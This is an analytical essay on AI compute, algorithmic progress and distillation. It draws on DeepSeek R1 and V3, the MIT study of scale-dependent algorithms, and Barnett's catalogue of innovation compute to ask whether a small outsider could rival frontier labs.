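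OpenAI kept the method behind o1 private when it announced the model in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with scores similar to o1's on many tests of mathematics and reasoning. Ho reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. He adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. That period also counts towards a developer's lead, because competitors don't yet know there is something to copy.

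*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a surprisingly simple method. The researchers started with V3's pretrained network and gave it mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and a program scored them for correctness and format. The score r of each answer was then compared with the others through

A = (r − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

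Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If four of the 16 answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers then each get an A of about 1.7, and the wrong ones about −0.6. Because DeepSeek compares the answers with each other, it doesn't need to train a second network to estimate how good an answer should be.

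Although the researchers didn't show the model how to reason, its score on AIME 2024, a competition for talented school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its own work. This version's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so the researchers added example answers and further rounds of training to produce R1. They published the method and the model's parameters, so four months after OpenAI announced o1, anyone could use a technique that OpenAI had kept to itself.

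R1 drew partly on DeepSeek's own earlier research, in which the company had developed GRPO, its way of comparing answers. DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's announcement that this kind of training could work very well, but it already had much of what it needed. Competitors will often be in this position when many researchers are working on related ideas, which makes a secret less valuable.

Researchers who change employers spread know-how too. Ho gives the example of people leaving OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French developer with much less compute, but others move from poorer developers or universities to richer companies. He cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. That gain is useful but much too small to make up for having a tenth of the compute.

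His main argument is that a method everyone can use leaves laboratories' relative positions unchanged. If one laboratory has ten times the compute of another and both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, their effective compute still differs by a factor of ten. Copying also doesn't replace research. MiniMax and Zhipu AI can learn from larger rivals, but they still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

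AlphaFold 2 and o1 are famous partly because others reproduced them. If a company has kept a valuable method secret for years, outsiders may not know it exists. The two cases are good evidence that others copy a visible breakthrough within months, but weaker evidence about techniques that improve a product without outsiders noticing.

### Copying a model through its outputs

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without knowing how they came about. DeepSeek demonstrated this with R1 by further training several smaller models from Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 examples. At around 5,000 tokens each, these examples total about 4 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth of the text used to pretrain V3.

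Epoch AI compares the results on AIME, a broader set of mathematics problems called MATH, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
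| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest model keeps most of R1's performance on MATH, but it loses more than half on the other two tests, so a comparison based only on MATH would greatly overstate how well distillation works. The 32-billion-parameter model is close to R1 on all three, although R1 has 671 billion parameters in total and can store much more knowledge.

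*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that small models distilled from R1 outperformed small models that DeepSeek trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. A developer with little compute can therefore do better by waiting to distil someone else's large model than by applying the published method to its own small one.

A company that sells access to its model has trouble preventing competitors from training on the model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. Ho estimates that these contain perhaps 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. A company can withhold its best model or sell it only to selected customers, but it then gives up revenue.

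Distilled models tend to do worse on knowledge and on tasks unlike the ones they trained on. Their developers still need to do their own reinforcement learning to match the leaders across a wide range of work. Ho doubts that distillation can close the compute gap, partly because of these limits.

### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek is the usual example of a small company matching the giants for a few million dollars. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this account of the cost, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour for an H800, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for the Chinese market:

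| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Training after that | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek's reported training compute is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* uses ordinary scaling formulas to predict 2.5 million chip hours, close to the reported figure, and concludes that DeepSeek's design follows the known scaling laws.

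But the $5.6 million covers only the final training run. It excludes salaries and, as the report states, earlier research and experiments on the design, methods and data. The last stage looks especially cheap because V3 learned to reason partly from the outputs of an early R1 model, whose cost is not in the table. Renting DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips for a full year at the same price would have cost about $36 million.

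The savings came from a lot of engineering. In a mixture of experts, a small router inside the network picks a few "experts", or groups of parameters, for each token. If the router keeps picking the same ones, some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affected how often the router picked it. After each training step, the program lowered the bonus of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. DeepSeek's engineers also stored many numbers in 8 bits, half the usual 16, and wrote software that let chips calculate while they exchanged data.

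DeepSeek's operation was still small by frontier standards. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024, about 200 times as many chips as DeepSeek's cluster. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1, so DeepSeek did save a lot of compute. But it was very far from a lone researcher, since it could run 2,000 chips for two months, rewrite the underlying software and build on its own earlier model.

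DeepSeek has since become much larger. In April 2026 it released V4, which runs on Huawei chips and was then the largest open-weight model (The Decoder, *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*). Its first fundraising valued it at more than $50 billion (Mint, *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about $3 billion himself and kept control. DeepSeek plans to spend the money on research and computing infrastructure. It reportedly also wants to at least double every department (Hale, 2026, *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*).

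DeepSeek's American rivals have raised far more. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* compares the deal with $65 billion for Anthropic and $122 billion for OpenAI earlier in 2026. Efficiency brought DeepSeek near the frontier, but staying there now seems to require the same things its rivals are buying.

### How far behind open models are

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shows how long rivals take to match the leaders' abilities, whether by copying, distillation or independent work.

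That distance has usually been less than a year. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds this even for open models that can run on a personal computer. In April 2026, Ho found that open models still trailed by a roughly constant amount of time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, although the gap in training compute had grown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company's strongest model matches the best closed ones on many reasoning tests, but developers tend to choose comparisons that favour their own models. Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu AI, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

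A constant lag means that the followers are improving as fast as the leaders. Compute can still matter, since the companies behind open models have also been buying more of it. An outsider with a new idea can't count on a year's head start just because the lag is one year. The followers need that year to match everything the leaders have done with far more compute, while a rich laboratory would have only the one idea to copy.

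Whether the gap seems to be closing also depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers whose spending grows exponentially with developers on a fixed budget, who benefit only from better chips and methods. On any measure with a maximum, such as an exam score, the gap between them eventually shrinks to zero. On a measure without a maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap usually persists or grows. For well-behaved measures, it disappears only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute.

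The same lead in compute can look large or negligible on an exam. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the compute, which implies that a developer with ten times the compute of a rival makes about 30% fewer errors. When the rival's model gets 20% of the questions wrong, the leader's gets 14% wrong, a gap of six points. When the rival's model gets 2% wrong, the leader's gets 1.4% wrong, a gap of only 0.6 points. Having 30% fewer errors still matters a great deal if a program has to complete a thousand steps without a mistake.

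### Keeping a discovery secret

An outsider would start with much less compute. Four H100s running for a year at 30% of their peak provide about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Grok 3, released in early 2025, took 12,000 times as much. To match it with that much compute, the outsider would need a 12,000-fold gain in efficiency, which is more than half the 22,000-fold gain that researchers have estimated for all the improvements in pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Someone who could afford a final run like DeepSeek-V3's would still need a gain of about 140-fold, which is more than the tenfold saving from reasoning methods and more than twice the largest developer advantage in the study of 809 models.

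The comparison assumes that the new method does the same things as existing ones, but with less compute. If it could do something that language models cannot do at any scale, as Byrnes expects, a laboratory that didn't know the method could not match it with any amount of compute, so the secret would be extremely valuable.

One person can keep a secret more easily than a company can, because they have no colleagues to hire away, no investors to inform and no customers whose conversations a rival can train on. They can also rent chips without explaining what they are for. Secrecy becomes harder when they want to turn the idea into money or more compute, because that usually means showing someone that it works. The demonstration of o1 was enough on its own to send rivals in the right direction.

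Some discoveries would be harder to copy than o1. Distillation transfers a model's abilities, but not necessarily the method that produced them. If an outsider found a way for a system to keep learning from experience, a rival could train a model to imitate the system's answers, but that model would still stop learning when training ended. The rival would have to work out the method, buy it or hire its inventor.

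After an ordinary demonstration, the outsider would probably have a lead of several months, because rivals would need time to work out the idea and then perhaps three months to train a large model with it. Half a year might be enough to publish, raise money or sell the idea for a fortune, but it is very little time to build an organisation that can compete at the frontier. A laboratory that copied the method would also have far more compute to use with it, and this advantage would be greater still for methods that become more valuable as compute grows.

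The hypothetical 0.8 probability that an outsider uses the idea before a laboratory copies it therefore looks much too high. Even 0.3 is generous unless the outsider can build a decisive system within a few months of the first convincing result, or before showing anyone anything. Byrnes thinks both are possible for a brain-like method. AlphaFold 2, o1 and DeepSeek's models are examples of neither, since all three came from organisations that already had thousands of chips or a rich parent company, and rivals were still close behind within a year.

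## Whether better algorithms pay off only at large scale

The estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They compared hundreds of language models and assumed that efficiency grew at a steady rate, which they estimated at 2.83 times a year, or a doubling every eight months.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency from better algorithms at small scale. They argue that most of the rest of the estimated gain appears only when developers use a lot of compute. If they are right, a large laboratory gets more than a small one out of the same published idea, and a researcher with a small budget may not notice how good an idea is.

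### Testing one change at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They then compared how much compute each network needed to predict unseen text equally well.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Keeping the numbers inside the network in a workable range before each attention step, instead of after it | 1.87 times |
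| A newer procedure for adjusting the parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 times |
| A newer way of telling the network where each token stands in the text | 1.44 times |
| A newer rule for turning a unit's input into its output | 1.17 times |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | less than 1.05 times |

If such gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but a direct comparison found it only 7.9 times as efficient. For four of the changes since 2017, multiplying their separate gains gives 3.55, while testing them together gave 1.33. The researchers suggest that the combined gains are smaller because the parts of a system fit each other. A modern car with the engine of a Model T might run worse than a real Model T, so swapping the engine would exaggerate how much of the car's improvement came from engines.

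Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took rough estimates from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these three factors and 7.9 together gives about 76, which is roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows

A test at one size cannot show whether a gain would grow with compute. The researchers therefore trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each design:

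L(C) = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is their estimate of the part of the error that compute cannot remove, and a larger α makes the rest fall faster.

| Design | A | α | Cut in removable error from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14% |
| Transformer with older components | 74.9 | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19% |

These curves give the compute-equivalent gain f(C), which is the compute the LSTM needs divided by the compute the modern transformer needs to reach the same error. This gain grows in proportion to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

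When the removable error was 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, in the same comparison as the earlier test, where the total error was 5.3. At a stricter threshold of 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. (Epoch AI's summary gives these gains as 6.3 and 26, which come from an earlier version of the paper.) At 2017 compute levels, the fitted curves give a gain of about 77 times.

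Improvements to the transformer since 2017 hardly changed its slope, and neither did the choice between AdamW and SGD. So almost all of the growth in the advantage comes from the switch to the transformer itself.

### The balance between model size and data

The other gain that grows with scale comes from how developers divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Two years later the DeepMind team that built Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. A developer with 100 times the compute would train a model about 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much text under the older rule, but would increase both tenfold under the newer one.

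The formula that DeepMind fitted explains why balance matters:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A larger model reduces only the second term, and more text reduces only the third. Continuing to enlarge the model without adding much text soon brings little improvement for the money spent.

The older rule was wrong partly because the OpenAI team had derived it from small models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it improves efficiency by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. They assume that developers used the older rule before 2022 and the newer one afterwards, but it is unclear what rule many developers followed.

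### Adding up the gains

The researchers take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the compute of a notable model in 2023. That is less than a thousandth of what GPT-4 took. At this level, extending the fitted curves gives the following gains since the LSTM:

| Source | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Mixtures of experts and other refinements | 2.6 times | 12% |
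| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add. The two scale-dependent changes gave gains of 352 and 3.7, whose base-10 logarithms are 2.55 and 0.57, for a sum of 3.12. The logarithm of 3,360 is 3.53, and 3.12 is 88% of that.

The total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The researchers have also revised it to 6,930 in the abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for ICML, a machine-learning conference. The scale-dependent changes account for a similar share of the revised total.

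Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithmic progress comes in rare jumps and may depend in future more on fundamentally new designs than on refining the current one. This supports the view that the field needs a new idea, although two changes in eleven years are not much to base a forecast on.

### How reliable the estimate is

The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 depend on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Ho, who reviewed an earlier version of the study for Epoch AI in February 2026, calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. Over that distance, a small error in the slopes greatly changes the result. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The curves fit the measured points very well, but nobody knows whether the slopes stay the same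 at larger scales.

The choice of LSTM could also have affected the result. Gundlach and colleagues used a simple one-layer network of a kind available in 2012, after finding that two layers did worse. But the field took many years to learn how to scale transformers well, and few people have made a similar effort with LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper slope, which would reduce the transformer's gain. A 2021 study of speech data gives the result some support, since it also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did, but several other studies found that changing the design made little difference to the slope.

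The 22,000-fold estimate is itself unreliable. Ho says the paper behind it, which he co-wrote, wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, has argued that correcting for bias could reduce the estimated progress by a factor of about ten. Epoch AI's 95% range for the annual gain is 1.5 to 64 times. At 1.5 times a year, the total gain over the same period would be only about 50-fold, and the tests on small models would account for all of it.

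*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one scale. Its estimate of the rate of progress was higher than the 2024 study's, though broadly consistent with it. Fast progress on benchmarks could still have causes other than algorithms whose benefits depend on scale.

### Better data as a rival explanation

Better data is the most plausible rival explanation, but Gundlach and colleagues did not test it. Their factor of 3 comes from a comparison of web datasets, in which most of the older datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other. In the same comparison, one newer dataset showed a tenfold gain.

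*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2's was mostly random web pages. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would do far better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Part of the measured gain in efficiency therefore comes from training models on more of what the tests measure.

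*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares improvements in data with improvements in model design from GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. The GPT-2-style data was about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Newer collections draw on the whole web, and some use a trained program to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. Better data made the larger difference, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

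Ho thinks both explanations are partly right. He points out that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than algorithms that need scale. Distillation can also contribute to such gains. DistilBERT, a compressed language model, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. As with other distilled models, the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the original.

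Not all improvements favour large runs. Tillman (2026) reviews several in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. One study claims that filtering the training data helps at low compute but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. If so, small developers gain most from filtering. Mixtures of experts seem to help more as compute grows. One study puts their gain at 7 times at 10^22 FLOP, and another puts it at 20 times at 10^20 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues used a fixed factor of 2. Replacing that with 7 would raise their total gain to about 11,800 times, of which scale-dependent changes would make up 97% on a log scale.

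Steven Byrnes, who expects a small group to find a new kind of AI, offers a broader breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*:

| Kind of improvement | Byrnes's estimate of its effect |
|---|---|
| Core learning method | A huge gain from the transformer, one important correction from Chinchilla, and probably less than 10 times from everything else since 2018 |
| Techniques for handling longer texts | Probably very important, but he has no figure |
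| Software tuned to particular chips and training set-ups | Perhaps 20 times compared with a hasty first version, and 3 times once the easy gains are gone |
| Better data, including distillation | Important, but he has no figure for frontier training |
| Additions such as reasoning, images and tools | Important, but not a matter of training efficiency |

For the first row, he allows a factor of 2 to 3 for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes combined, and another 2 for anything the MIT study missed, which multiply to at most 9. Most of these numbers are guesses or come from an earlier version of that study, so they do not independently confirm it.

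Byrnes also explains how increases in compute can look like algorithmic progress. If developers had only made the transformer larger since 2018, without improving it, and its advantage over the LSTM had grown tenfold, the usual method would show tenfold algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixtures of experts. If developers train them with ever more compute, their efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at a constant factor of 2.

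### What a large laboratory gains from the same idea

The MIT researchers estimate that algorithmic progress at 10^16 FLOP may have been only about 20-fold, compared with a 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years. Someone training very small models may therefore have gained more from cheaper chips than from new algorithms, while a developer near the frontier saw improvements of thousands of times from algorithms alone.

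The fitted curves also show that a new idea can increase the advantage of having more compute, even if every laboratory learns of it at the same time. Suppose one laboratory has ten times as much compute as another. If both use LSTMs, the one with more compute has 14% less removable error. If both switch to the transformer, it has 19% less. With LSTMs, it would have needed about 24 times its rival's compute to get that 19% advantage.

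However, after both laboratories switch from LSTMs to transformers, the poorer one still needs ten times as much compute to match the richer one, just as it did before. It would have been much worse off keeping the LSTM.

Tillman suggests that compute also makes good ideas easier to recognise. A new method usually has to compete with an older one that many people have spent years tuning. If the transformer were unknown in 2026, a good one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 1,000 at today's scale, and even a badly built one might do so by a factor of 100. A researcher would need little judgement to see that it was better. At a small scale, the difference would be much smaller, and a researcher might blame it on luck or poor tuning.

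### What a small test can miss

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is visible even in small tests. The gain of 7.9 at 10^15 FLOP is already large, and one H100 chip could do that much computation in about a second at its theoretical peak. If one extends the fitted curves to smaller scales, the LSTM is better only below about 10^13 FLOP.

The Chinchilla correction is a much better example of an improvement that matters only at large scale. At 10^20 FLOP, it saves less than a fifth of the compute, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise. It became valuable only once developers were training much larger models, and Byrnes suspects that this is partly why nobody noticed the mistake it corrected earlier.

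Reinforcement learning for reasoning may also pay off only at large scale, because a model learns from it only if it sometimes gets the right answer. In the method DeepSeek used for R1, if all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem. As Ho observes, training GPT-2 this way would probably have been a waste of time, although someone could have had the idea then. Tillman expects such training to depend strongly on scale but has found no conclusive evidence that it does.

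Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." So a researcher with a small budget can give up on a good idea or spend years on a bad one.

It helps to train models of several sizes and compare the slopes, as the MIT researchers did. Their final experiments took only three days on eight V100s, an NVIDIA chip released in 2017. A small group can therefore discover that one method improves faster with size than another. That is a good reason to try the method at a larger scale, but the range from 485 to 35,860 shows how poorly small experiments predict the result.

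### Whether the field found what it was looking for

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that scale-dependence might reflect what researchers were looking for, rather than being a property of good algorithms, as assumed so far.

They begin with the usual assumption that an AI system's capability is the product of its algorithms' efficiency, A, and its training compute, T:

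capability = A · T

They contrast this with an extreme case in which better algorithms need more compute to be of any use:

capability = min(A, T) · T

If A is 100 and T is 10, the first formula gives 1,000 and the second gives 100. Raising A to 1,000 would multiply the first result by ten but leave the second unchanged until someone bought more compute. Cunningham and colleagues think the MIT study shows "conclusively" that the first formula is wrong. The study gives good reason to doubt that formula, but experiments on models of up to 29 million parameters are not enough to settle the question.

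They then suggest that the field may have found algorithms suited to large runs because it was spending more and more on compute. If compute had stayed scarce, researchers would have had little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to show that they worked. They would have looked for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories still do to some extent. If the field could no longer add compute, it might therefore keep making progress, but of a different kind.

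Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits how the MIT researchers chose methods to study. They picked ones that developers still use in large models. Developers would have dropped a method that worked very well for small models but stopped helping in larger ones, so the researchers would not have included it. Most of the methods they tested had about the same effect at every scale they tried, so the case that good algorithms need scale depends mainly on the transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

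If Cunningham and colleagues are right, large laboratories may have missed good methods for small runs, and an outsider would be at less of a disadvantage in looking for them. Such a method would still have to make up for an enormous difference in compute to produce a leading system, and cutting a small developer's compute needs by 90% would not be nearly enough. Byrnes's brain-like learner might make up the difference, since he expects it to reach human level on a handful of chips. The history of methods that developers selected for large models is weak evidence against it.

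## How much compute it takes to find and test a new idea

Researchers have published many of the methods behind today's open-weight models, often with enough detail to work out how much compute the original experiments used. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute behind 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took no more compute than GPT-2's training run in 2019, and about half took no more hardware than eight H100 chips. A lone researcher could have afforded many of these experiments. However, the compute used in such experiments has been growing by about 2.5 times a year, and the published experiments account for only part of the compute needed to get a new idea working.

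### The cost of 36 innovations

Barnett chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the best open models at release and their developers described the training in detail. He also went through the three earlier models they are based on. He listed pretraining methods that the developers used, which excludes widely cited papers that few people apply. For each method, he read the original paper and added up the compute for every model the researchers had trained, including runs in which they changed one component to see what it contributed. Some researchers gave him their figures directly. He also recorded how many operations per second their hardware could perform.

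The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, but training programs rarely reach that speed. At 40% of the peak, one H100 would need

4 × 10^19 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 100,000 seconds

or about 28 hours. The researchers at Google used one machine with eight older chips, which would have needed five and a half days even at full speed.

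The next table makes the same calculation for other innovations. It uses $2 per chip hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for a similar chip.

| Innovation | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Time on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of dividing text into tokens (2015) | 9 × 10^18 | 6 hours | $13 |
| AdamW, a procedure for adjusting the parameters (2017) | 1.8 × 10^19 | 12 hours | $24 |
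| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 28 hours | $56 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 18 days | $860 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | 1.05 × 10^23 | 8 years | $146,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts several tokens at once (2024) | 3.85 × 10^23 | 30 years | $535,000 |

A single H100 running at this speed for a year would provide about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, enough for 16 of the 27 innovations that took a significant amount of compute. But two of the 16 are methods for dividing work among many chips, so nobody could have tested them properly on one chip.

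The other nine innovations took almost no compute. Most of them perform the same calculations more efficiently, so the researchers knew that the model would come out the same and only had to measure speed or memory use. But these measurements often needed a lot of chips. The most demanding of the nine, a combination of techniques for splitting a large model across a cluster, used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. Renting that many for an hour at the same price would cost $960, if a cloud company would rent out a connected cluster for such a short time.

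Universities produced seven of the 36 innovations. Six of the seven took less than 10^21 FLOP, or about a month on one H100, although one of them used a cluster comparable to 400 H100s. The exception was a method for finishing a training run on especially good data, which took more compute than the Chinchilla study. Among the 27 innovations that took a significant amount of compute, universities produced five of the nine that took less than 10^21 FLOP, but only one of the 18 that took more. Academics could therefore keep up with companies mostly when a small experiment was enough.

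The recent experiments took much more compute than the figure of one half for the whole catalogue suggests. Eight of the innovations date from 2024, and seven of them would each take more than five years on one H100. The eighth, DeepSeek's method of giving each expert an adjustable bonus to spread the work evenly, would take 80 days.

Barnett estimates that the compute used in these experiments, excluding innovations that took almost none, grew 2.53 times a year, with a 95% range of 1.86 to 3.38. The number of operations a dollar buys grew only about 1.3 times a year as chips improved, so the cost of a typical experiment roughly doubled every year. If the trend continued to 2028, the median experiment would take 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per H100 hour. The median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

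Researchers with more chips also tend to run larger experiments, whether or not their idea requires it, so the trend shows how much compute they chose to use, which may be well above what they needed. Compute for frontier training runs is growing faster, by about 4.5 times a year. The typical experiment is therefore becoming more expensive for an individual but smaller compared with the models in which developers hope to use the result.

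### What the catalogue leaves out

Failed experiments are the most important omission. A paper usually reports the version that worked and some comparisons, but not the earlier attempts. Suppose one idea in 20 works, and testing each takes as much compute as grouped-query attention, a memory-saving method from 2023. One test would take 55 days on a single H100, and all 20 would take about three years. A large laboratory could run them at the same time and finish in days. A careful researcher would abandon some of the bad ideas early, which is why Barnett treats his figures as a minimum for the compute researchers used, but not for the compute they needed.

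DeepSeek's publications give some idea of how much experimental compute is missing from the catalogue. Five of the catalogued innovations came from DeepSeek, and the experiments listed for them used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total, about a sixth of the compute in V3's final training run. If DeepSeek used at least as much compute on all its experiments as on that run, the catalogue leaves out over 80% of its experimental compute.

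The figures also leave out most later checks at a larger scale. One exception is "fill-in-the-middle" training, in which a model learns to supply a missing passage between two pieces of text or code. The original experiments took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek then used more, 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, to test the method for its own models.

The hardware figures are less complete than the compute figures. Barnett could find them for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and for none of the eight from 2024. Fourteen of those 23 fit within the capacity of eight H100s, but the share is probably lower among the other 13, because they include several of the largest experiments.

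The catalogue also covers only pretraining methods in open models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may use private methods that took much more compute to develop. The catalogue leaves out methods for training models to reason, which could have taken quite different amounts of compute. Developers are more likely to cite their own research than an outsider's, which could make small groups look less important than they were.

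Finally, the researchers in this history mostly had plenty of compute. Barnett suggests that, with less, they would have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones sooner and looked for different kinds of ideas. He therefore thinks limits on compute would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they were very tight.

### Whether the largest advances need large experiments

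Even if half of the innovations needed little compute, they could be the less important half. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain in efficiency to methods that help small models little or not at all. If he is right, someone with a few chips could find useful improvements but would probably miss the largest ones.

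Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, based the essay on a paper he wrote with colleagues there. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into two kinds. "Compute-independent" methods help by a similar factor at any scale, while "compute-dependent" ones give most of their benefit at large scale. Drawing on earlier publications, the paper estimates that the transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain and mixtures of experts a 7- to 11-fold one, and it classes both as compute-dependent. Its examples of compute-independent methods each gave less than a twofold gain.

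They also trained small versions of GPT-2 in two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They recorded the unmodified model's error after 50,000 training steps, then counted how many steps each modified model needed to reach the same error. A modified model that needed half as many steps had a gain of 2. If a modified model never reached that error, they compared how quickly the two models had reached the modified model's best result.

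| Method | Class | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory while a model writes | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which relates each token to only some of the earlier ones | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
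| Rotary embeddings, which tell the network how far apart tokens are | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A critic replied on an online forum that the essay had asked the wrong question. A method's gain may well grow with compute, but researchers want to know whether small experiments can predict that growth. The critic also pointed out that the transformer, mixtures of experts and multi-query attention, the largest advances the essay discusses, all began with experiments of around 10^19 FLOP. Grok 3 took about 46 million times as much compute. The critic estimates that 10^19 FLOP takes about an hour on an H100. It is closer to three hours at the chip's peak speed and seven at 40% of it, but the difference hardly affects the argument.

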